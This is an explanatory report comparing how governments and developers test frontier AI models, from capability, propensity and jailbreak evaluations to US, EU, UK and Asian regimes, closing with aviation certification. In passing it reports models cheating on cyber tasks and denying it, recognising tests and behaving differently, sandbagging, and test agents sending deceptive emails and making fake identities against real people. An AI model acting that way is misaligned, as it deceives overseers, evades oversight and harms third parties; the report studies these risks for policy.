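# National and International Frameworks for Evaluating Frontier AI Models

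## What evaluating a frontier model involves

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The same model can write software, answer questions in biology and operate a computer for hours without help. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do, what it tends to do, or what people can make it do despite its safeguards. Developers evaluate their own models before release, and a few private laboratories and government institutes also test them. The governments involved have very different powers under separate laws and agreements, although a new model often reaches users in all their countries on the same day.

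"Frontier" has no fixed boundary. Nine countries and the European Union compare testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The Network's *Best Practice* (2026) applies the word to models with "cutting-edge capabilities", a standard that changes with every release. Legislators want a standard they can check. According to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's 2025 law covers models that are general in output, adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. That threshold measures the computing used to build a model, so someone still has to test the model to learn what it can do.

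### The kinds of test

A capability evaluation gives the model tasks and counts how many it completes. In many evaluations, software or another language model grades the answers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden string of text. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025.

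Exercises like these test one skill at a time, but a real attack combines dozens. An agent test measures whether a model can work through a long task, using tools and choosing its own next step. UK AISI built one such test, The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. By December 2026 the institute had a much harder network, Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, the fastest of which cost about $50, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the model's cyber safeguards were switched off, no security team was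 watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore strong evidence about the model's ability but only weak evidence about what a member of the public could do with the released version.

Some agent tests take place outside simulated environments. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes tests in which evaluators typically give the model one long task, often involving live users or services, and read its logs closely instead of relying on a single score.

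Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. In July 2026, UK AISI tested whether five frontier models would cheat on cyber tasks. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that all five did, and that most would not admit it when asked. Propensity is hard to measure because some models can distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, so good behaviour in a test the model has recognised gives testers very little information. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* lists this ability among the report's findings.

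In safeguard testing, testers attack the protections around the model, usually with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round its refusals. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a real improvement against the attacks in the set, but attackers will write new ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, concedes that the most dangerous strategies may be discovered only after release.

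A human uplift study compares how people perform with and without a model's help. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift as the change in a user's capacity to cause harm when a frontier model assists. For example, researchers might recruit volunteers with no laboratory training and ask them all to plan the same harmless biological procedure. Half may use the model and half only a search engine, and experts mark the plans without knowing which group wrote them. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' marks. Such a study comes closest to measuring what governments worry about, but it is slow because researchers must recruit participants and give them time to learn to use the model well.

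The score in every kind of test depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is displaying it. Testers see only performance. If they use clumsy prompts or stop the model early, a failure is weak evidence about its competence. Scores also depend on the limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute caps one set of tasks at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over the years, and that this cap understates what the models can do. The institute allows up to 100 million tokens on the simulated networks, and scores were still rising at that limit. It also tested a later version of Mythos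 Preview, released under the same name, which solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the first version. A score therefore applies to a particular version of a model, with particular tools and a particular token limit, and a report that omits these details is hard for others to use.

### Test, audit, certificate and decision

People often treat these four as the same thing, which causes quite a lot of confusion about AI testing. The standard vocabulary comes from ISO and IEC, the two organisations behind most worldwide technical standards. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". Testing is one activity within it, and means finding out a characteristic of something by a set procedure. A test needs no pass mark, so "three of ten attempts" is a complete result.

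An auditor gathers evidence on how far a company, process or product meets requirements set in advance. An auditor might check whether an AI developer ran the tests it had promised to run, but not examine the model itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is closer to an audit than to a test because it examines companies' written safety policies, and a company with an excellent policy can still have a dangerous model.

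Certification goes one step further, with an independent body stating in writing that the requirements have been met. ISO/IEC adds that this statement is not in itself a legal guarantee. A model cannot be certified without a written requirement, however many tests it has been through.

The decision to release a model is a separate step, because it also depends on benefits, safeguards, competitors and appetite for risk. The first version of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from spring 2026, each solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic held its model back as too powerful for general release, as Shah (2026) notes in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that sceptics of the alarm over Mythos cite this launch, which was not followed by a cyber catastrophe. The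 two companies could make opposite decisions after the same result because the evaluation did not include a rule about what to do.

A developer can attach a rule to an evaluation's result. OpenAI, for example, describes an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra that could block its own staff from using the model. A capability threshold is a similar rule that makes extra safeguards, review or delay compulsory once a model reaches a set level of measured ability. A model that crosses a threshold can still be released, as OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra after rating it "Critical" for cyber capability.

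### The chain of conformity assessment

Between a worry about a model and a decision that another country will honour lie seven links.

| Link | What it means for a frontier model | Who can stand there |
|---|---|---|
| Write the requirement | "Extra safeguards if the model can take over a company network unaided" | Legislature, regulator, standards body, developer, customer (in a contract) |
| Fix the test method | Which network, how many attempts, what token budget, which tools | Standards body, state institute, developer, private evaluator |
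| Qualify the evaluator | Check competence, impartiality and security | Accreditation body, regulator |
| Run the test | Obtain the right version and record what it does | Developer, customer, private evaluator, state institute |
| Judge the result | Compare the score with the requirement | Certification body, regulator, developer's safety staff |
| Take the decision | Release, restrict, delay, or buy | Developer, customer, regulator with the legal power |
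| Accept or refuse it elsewhere | Use the result abroad, or test again | Foreign regulator, foreign customer |

ISO/IEC classifies the people in the last column by their interest in the outcome. The provider is the first party, anyone with a user's interest is the second, and a body independent of the provider and without a user's interest is the third. An outside laboratory that works on a developer's behalf and under its control still counts as first party. The ISO/IEC vocabulary lists regulators as an example of second parties because they protect users. In AI policy, "third-party evaluator" usually has a looser meaning, covering any body that tests a model and is neither its developer nor its customer, including government institutes.

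A technical standard cannot determine who must do the testing. ANSI, the American standards institute, explains in its training material that under ISO's neutrality principle, a conformity assessment standard must be usable by first, second, and third parties and may not require third-party assessment. A government that wants an outsider to test frontier models has to require it in a law or a contract.

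The early steps are currently the weak ones. Developers have written many of the thresholds themselves. UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, does not seek to mandate requirements, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). Its American counterpart is CAISI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the US standards agency NIST. When CAISI published draft testing practices in January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Accreditation, which is formal confirmation that an evaluator is competent and impartial for a defined kind of test, is also at an early stage. Evaluators can themselves cause harm. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents in one of them acted against real people, an incident its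 staff discuss in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Why the question crosses borders

Frontier developers are based in a few countries, mainly the United States and China, but have customers worldwide. A government with no domestic developer has to ask a foreign company for access before release, and that company's home government may object. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, quotes a senior US official's explanation that "they’re American companies". Both firms had already launched the models, so if the reports are right, the public had access to them before UK AISI did.

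The obvious remedy of having every government test everything would take time. According to Constantin, UK AISI worked on GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, from 10 to 13 November, and a typical successful attack on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. At four days each, ten governments testing one after another would need forty days. Testing in parallel would require ten sets of specialists and, unless the governments shared, ten networks that each take months to build. It would also require ten secure places to run a model without its safeguards, each adding another place from which something could escape.

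Having one country do all the testing saves time but leaves gaps. If its testers do not look for a risk, such as harmful answers in a language they do not speak, no other country will examine it either. Other governments may not know that the testers missed it if the results stay confidential.

### What "complementary" means

Frameworks are complementary when the bodies in them meet three conditions. They divide the work so that important risks are tested without too much duplication. They use comparable methods so that one body can interpret another's scores. And they can use each other's results. This may take the form of reliance, where an authority treats a foreign assessment as evidence but makes its own decision, or of mutual recognition, where the parties agree in advance to accept specified results or certificates.

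Any of the three can exist without the others. At least two outside evaluators ran different tests on GPT-6 Astra, which is a kind of division of work. In UK AISI's tests, the model solved Zero Energy, a network that follows many best practices of cyber defence, in all 11 runs that finished. The security firm Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". These findings probably don't conflict, but without a shared definition of "hardened", a regulator who holds both reports cannot be sure. The Frontier Model Forum, from the developers' side, also complains that the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results difficult to compare.

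Tests of different models can be comparable without being identical, since a prompt that suits one model may make another perform poorly. The Network advises evaluators always to score answers in the same way, but to let prompts and settings vary between models when the aim is to find out the most that each can do.

### One model, three governments

In a hypothetical example, three governments test a model called Kestrel. All three have adopted an identically worded rule that a model able to take over a small company network without human help needs extra safeguards before release. They use the same simulated network, and each counts a single success in ten attempts as proof that the model can do it.

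Country A allows 10 million tokens per attempt. Kestrel fails ten times, and Country A clears the release. Country B allows 100 million, sees three successes, and orders a delay until the developer adds safeguards. Country C also allows 100 million, but it tests a newer version two weeks later and sees six successes. Its institute cannot block the release, so it publishes a warning and the release goes ahead there.

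To find the link responsible, change one at a time. Give A the larger budget, and it would very probably see at least one success and reach B's finding, so A and B differ because of the test method. Between B and C the scores catch the eye, three against six, and the developer did supply a different version. But both scores are over the line. Had C tested the older version it would have published the same warning, because what separates it from B is the power to decide. A treaty on token budgets would do nothing for B and C, and a stronger law in A would not have changed A's answer. (The scores in B and C are the ones UK AISI recorded for the two versions of Mythos Preview, so a spread like this is realistic.)

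Kestrel then goes on sale in A and C, where anyone can use it against a company in B. The last link could have prevented half of this. B had finished its ten runs before A cleared the release, but A's rules accepted only tests run at A's own budget, so A's officials could not count the three successful runs.

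## Who tests frontier models now, and with what powers

Unlike the three governments in the Kestrel example, real governments do not share one rule, and their powers over a release differ even more than those of Countries A, B and C. Of the regimes described here, only China's requires developers to complete an official procedure before offering a model to the public, and that procedure deals mainly with the content of the model's answers. The European Union can fine a developer and order a model off the market, but it does not approve models beforehand. The United Kingdom tests models extensively but cannot block their release. In the United States testing is officially voluntary, although in June 2026 the government's use of export controls took two of Anthropic's models offline.

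### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI, the testing centre inside NIST, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI reached the first agreements in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

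Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure the model's ability without first getting past its refusals. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests and send comments through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where testers can presumably use material that the developer may not see.

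NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses CAISI's new name and official abbreviation, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks the centre should concentrate on. CAISI also looks for backdoors and other covert behaviour in models from countries the government regards as adversaries. Its remit includes representing American interests abroad and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. A foreign regulator that wants CAISI's help with a test may therefore be asking an agency whose job includes arguing against that regulator's rules.

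It has become harder to know what CAISI will publish. In June 2026 administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause may not have covered everything, because CAISI's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June that is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

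CAISI cannot delay a release. Its findings matter if the developer or a more powerful part of the government chooses to act on them.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, whose text is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a second testing route, under the national security agencies, in four steps:

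1. Agencies develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and fix a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, consults other officials and decides whether a model is over the threshold. If it is, it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
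4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to partners, which may be well before the public launch. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and its partners another 14, the public would get the model 44 days after the government did. That is a long time when leading developers sometimes release several models in two months.

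Only cyber capability counts towards the threshold, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had only mediocre hacking ability would not become a covered frontier model. Because the benchmark is classified, developers see the assessments only "as appropriate", and most foreign governments cannot compare the scores with their own.

The order gives the NSA's director a large role in two steps of conformity assessment, since the agency helps to set the threshold and its director then judges models against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision. It accepts that another assessor would add time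 and cost. These seem justified when nobody else can inspect the threshold, though the research centres have long-standing contracts with the Department of Defense and so would not be complete outsiders.

The order also required agencies to design the voluntary framework through which developers would take part. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that they had finished by the deadline. The White House then presented the framework only to leading AI companies. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

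Public knowledge of the terms comes from people who were briefed on them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers models that are closed, show state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. One of Nolan's sources says the last two conditions are not clearly defined. The government wants a version as close to launch-ready as possible, which avoids the problem of testing one model and releasing another. Officials from several agencies run the review. The model reportedly stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs while it is reviewed, and the developer's own employees have only limited use of it.

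If the reports are right, that last term would be quite significant, because companies use unreleased models internally for months and most testing rules apply only from release.

The framework appears not to cover open-weight models, including the Chinese releases that, in Nolan's account, worry Washington most, although a voluntary American scheme could hardly have compelled Chinese firms to submit them. Smaller American developers complain that customers may come to prefer closed models that the government has examined.

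### Export controls and a delayed launch

Order 14409 expressly says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The law journal Just Security argues that the order could not have created a licensing system by itself, because the president would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress. However, American law already lets the Commerce Department require a licence for exports of sensitive technology.

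On 12 June, ten days after the order, the department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered any foreign person worldwide. Kahn (2026) reported that it also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, and that Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone late that evening. The government had not published the directive at the time, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

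Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 about two weeks later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent that time working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). It is unclear from his explanation whether Fable had to pass a test, or which one.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 followed on 26 June. The company had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it began with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, whose names it shared with officials. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given the green light for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* puts these events together and concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. (Conner wrote this article as well as the October one, so the two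 are not independent assessments.)

The argument depends on why OpenAI agreed. The Center for American Progress infers that it did so because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. The timing fits, but OpenAI was already discussing its plans with the government and might have agreed to a short delay anyway. Still, a developer deciding whether to refuse a "voluntary" review now has to consider that the same government can block sales of its model overnight. Foreign governments can learn from this that the United States can stop a release, that the Commerce Department holds this power rather than the testers, and that no public rule links test results to when that power is used.

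### The Accord

On 29 September 2026 leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord). It calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
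- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

In December the companies agreed on dates with the government's AI task force. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for the controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

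The Accord is mostly about auditing in the sense used earlier. For example, an auditor could test whether a company's software stops an agent from leaving its test environment, without measuring how good the agent is at hacking. This is useful because several recent incidents happened when models reached real systems from test environments. But such an audit wouldn't produce a capability score that another government could use.

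President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Congress remains at an impasse over legislation. The Accord leaves room for later laws, but Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that for now it formalises industry self-regulation. Its signatories also differ from the companies that have agreements with CAISI. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the Accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but were not among the companies with CAISI agreements up to May.

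### California and New York

American states have filled part of the gap with disclosure laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue of more than $500 million.

Such a company has to publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. When the company releases a new frontier model, it has to publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It may use none, as long as it discloses that. It also sends California's Office of Emergency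 Services regular summaries of the risks from its own internal use of models.

California can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The penalty gives developers a reason to report their tests honestly, but the law does not require good results. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in force from 1 January 2027, imposes similar publication duties and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. Neither state runs tests or approves releases.

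A company can publish the same report for every market, so these duties have effects well beyond the two states. Ziosi (2026) likewise says in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements its law has global consequences.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the only regime here that both legally requires developers to evaluate frontier models for severe risks and lets a regulator demand access and run its own tests. It applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based.

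The strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, the law presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The European threshold is a tenth of California's, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the strictest European duties but outside California's law.

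Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

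#### The Code of Practice

"State of the art" is vague, so the Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Developers may sign it to show that they comply, and those that don't sign must show compliance by other adequate means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta declined in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers evaluation.

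That chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of people. When eliciting a model's capabilities, testers are to match what realistic misusers could achieve and guard against models that underperform on purpose. Country A in the Kestrel example would have had trouble meeting this requirement with its 10 million tokens.

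The Code also calls for independent external evaluators in addition to the developer's own tests. A signatory can do without them if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if an early search for qualified evaluators has failed. The second exception is understandable because few qualified evaluators exist, but it means that a shortage could leave a model tested only by its developer.

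The developer sends its results to the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, in a report due around the time of release. The public gets a summary only if publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

#### When the Commission tests a model itself

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself when the developer's documents are not enough to establish whether the developer is obeying the law. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises on general-purpose models. The panel can send an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level.

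The office may appoint outside experts, including panel members, to do the testing. It can demand access through the model's API or other technical means, and can ask for source code. Before making a formal demand, it can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, which may settle how the testing will work.

If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 lets it ask the developer to comply with the law, reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access for an evaluation.

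Europe has the strongest formal powers, but they work mainly after release. A developer does not need permission to release a model, and customers may have used it for months by the time the EU's AI Office has identified a concern, requested documents, consulted the member states' AI Board and tested the model. A recall of an open-weight model would come too late, because people would already have copies.

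#### Why notified bodies do not examine these models

The AI Act requires certification before sale for some "high-risk" AI systems. A notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated, examines the product and issues a certificate. This procedure applies to AI in many medical devices and to some biometric systems. Most other high-risk systems, such as software for sorting job applicants, need only an internal check by the provider.

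A frontier model does not go through either procedure because the Act treats a model as a component and regulates it separately from the finished system. A notified body examines a system with an intended purpose, such as finding tumours in scans, and can check whether the system finds them accurately enough. A general-purpose model has no single purpose to test against, and its most worrying abilities are often unintended. National authorities designate notified bodies, while the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

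The separation ends when a company builds a frontier model into a product. A diagnostic device that uses one, for example, may need a certificate from a notified body even though the model itself has none. That certificate would cover how well the model performs in diagnosis, not whether it can attack a power station.

### The United Kingdom

UK AISI is part of the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no statutory right to access a model or to stop one. It negotiates access with developers, often before release, and tests for cyber, chemical and biological risks, weak safeguards, and models' tendency to act against their users' or developers' wishes.

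The institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows what it can achieve without legal powers. It had no say in Anthropic's decision to hold the model back, but its result gave other governments a public measurement that did not come from the company. Otherwise, they would have had to rely on Anthropic's own claim, which was also good publicity for the company.

In July the institute tested the successor model Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with internet access and with important cyber safeguards turned off. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute attributed the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, and began building new network controls and live monitoring. Nobody outside the institute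 had the authority to check its test environment in advance, so the incident shows that government testers need oversight too.

UK AISI publishes more about individual models than its American counterpart does, and most of its influence comes from publishing. But a developer or its home government can withdraw its access to models, so the White House's reported request in September that American authorities test new models first mattered a great deal. Conner says it remains an open question whether the unpublished American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

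### South Korea, Japan, Singapore and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, comes closest to the European approach. If a system is trained with more than 10^26 operations and meets further criteria, its developer must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can investigate and order a company to correct or stop a violation. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. Korea's AI safety institute carries out evaluations and research, but developers have no general duty to give it a model before release.

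Japan relies on cooperation. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no penalties, although the government can investigate harmful cases and give companies guidance. The Japan AI Safety Institute publishes guides to evaluation and red teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

Singapore has no general AI law. Its safety institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, works on test methods, and the government-backed AI Verify Foundation provides voluntary testing tools for companies. Much of this work concerns finished applications and how models behave in Asian languages, a subject that American and British testers could easily neglect.

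China requires more before release than any of them, but for different reasons. Since August 2023, the Interim Measures for generative AI services have required providers whose public services could influence opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, regulators also test the models themselves. The rules cover only services available to the public in mainland China.

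The national standard behind the assessment sets a pass mark, which most Western evaluations lack. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer, so a model that refuses everything fails. The listed risks mostly concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a model could pass easily and still be able to take over a company network. The regulator publishes lists of the services that have filed, but not their scores.

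### One developer under several regimes

If an American company is about to launch a closed model that was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and is very good at breaking into networks, the model's hacking ability could be assessed five times. The company's own staff test it. CAISI may then test it under its agreement with the company, the NSA may run the classified benchmark, and UK AISI may use its simulated networks. The EU Code also normally requires an outside evaluator to assess cyber offence. No rule obliges any of these authorities to accept another's result.

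Some of this repetition is useful. UK AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra contained a setup error that a second team with a different setup would probably not have repeated. But each team may build its own environment and use its own token limit, which is wasteful and makes the results hard to compare.

The rules can also conflict over access. The American framework reportedly keeps the model for up to 30 days in a secure environment that the company's own staff can barely use. During that period, the company may also need to give a European evaluator time for a thorough test, and UK AISI may be asking for its own copy. June's export controls could have produced a worse conflict, because under a letter like Anthropic's, a company would need an American licence to give its model to a foreign evaluator. If the Commission demanded access under Article 92 and Washington refused the licence, the company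 would have to either face a European fine or break American law. No such case has become public, and the controls on Anthropic were brief, but neither side has published a rule for resolving such a conflict.

The same company would face fewer tests if some of its circumstances changed. If it releases the model's weights, the American framework apparently no longer applies, though the European duties do. If it has no agreement with CAISI and the model's dangerous skill is in biology, no federal scheme described here provides for a test. If it keeps the model for internal use, California receives a summary of the risks, but most other regimes have little power over it until release. Only the EU Code makes testing for harmful manipulation compulsory, and a developer that has not signed the Code can propose a different way to comply.

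| Regime | Legal basis and body | Models covered | Access and timing | Risks tested | What becomes public | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: CAISI agreements | Voluntary agreements; CAISI | Models from developers that sign | Before and after release, often with safeguards reduced | Cyber, biological, chemical; backdoors in foreign models | Some assessments; reported pause from June 2026 | None |
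| US: Order 14409 and August framework | Executive order; NSA decides which models count | "Covered frontier models"; open-weight models apparently left out | Voluntary, up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Cyber | Neither the benchmark nor the framework | None under the order; Commerce has used export controls separately |
| US: the Accord | Voluntary pledge; company teams, external auditors, board committees | Frontier models of six companies | The company decides; auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | Whether controls on cyber, biological, chemical and alignment risks work | No duty to publish audits announced | None |
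| California and New York | State laws; developers assess their own models | Above 10^26 operations; main duties for revenue above $500 million | No state right to test models | Catastrophic risks | Safety frameworks and summaries of assessments | No approval; fines for violations |
| European Union | AI Act; developers, outside evaluators, EU AI Office | Systemic-risk models, presumed above 10^25 operations | Report around release; AI Office can demand access | Weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, manipulation | Summaries where necessary | No prior approval; can restrict, withdraw or recall, and fine |
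| United Kingdom | No statute; UK AISI | Models that developers agree to share | Negotiated, often before release | Cyber, chemical, biological, safeguards, propensity | Many results | None |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act; developers report to the science ministry | Above 10^26 operations, with further criteria | Developer submits results; ministry can investigate | Safety risks over the system's life | No general duty to publish results | No prior approval; can order a violation to stop |
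| Japan | AI Promotion Act; Japan AI Safety Institute | No fixed class | Voluntary | Broad safety testing | Guides and research | None |
| Singapore | No general AI law; safety institute and AI Verify | Models and applications that companies submit | Voluntary | Application safety, languages | Tools and research | None |
| China | Interim Measures; Cyberspace Administration | Public services that could influence opinion | Assessment and filing before launch | Mainly content | Lists of filed services | Can prevent a public launch |

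## How aviation certifies aircraft across borders

Aviation has rules for whose result counts when several countries want to examine the same aircraft, but no such rule exists for an AI model that both the United States and the European Union want to test. The authority in the country where a manufacturer designs an airliner examines it first and most thoroughly. Other authorities check selected parts of that work, and a treaty obliges countries to let in aircraft that meet minimum standards. The system has a very good safety record, but it let a flawed aircraft, Boeing's 737 MAX, into service in dozens of countries.

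### Approving a design

An American manufacturer with a new airliner applies to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate, which approves the design. FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases, and much of the argument about requirements happens before the main tests begin.

Early on, the FAA sets the certification basis, which is the list of rules the design has to meet. Most of these rules come from standing regulations for large aeroplanes. According to the FAA's *Transport Airplanes*, multi-engine aircraft with more than 19 seats must be certified in this category. If the design has a feature the regulations did not foresee, the FAA adds special conditions. It can also grant exemptions, or accept an unusual feature if the manufacturer shows that it is equally safe.

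The manufacturer then writes certification plans that state, for each rule, whether it will show compliance by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The FAA evaluates these plans in advance, which makes later disputes about what counts as a pass less likely. Inspectors check that the prototype matches the design, and pilots fly it.

Flight tests cannot show that an aircraft meets the strictest requirement. According to *Certification of Aircraft, Design and Production*, no single fault may cause a catastrophic system failure, and the probability of such a failure must be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would take about 333 years to reach a billion hours. Engineers therefore calculate the probability from the failure rates of individual parts and assumptions about how the parts and the crew interact. The limit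 applies to each kind of failure separately. If an aircraft had a hundred possible catastrophic failures, all exactly at the limit, the same fleet would average one about every three years.

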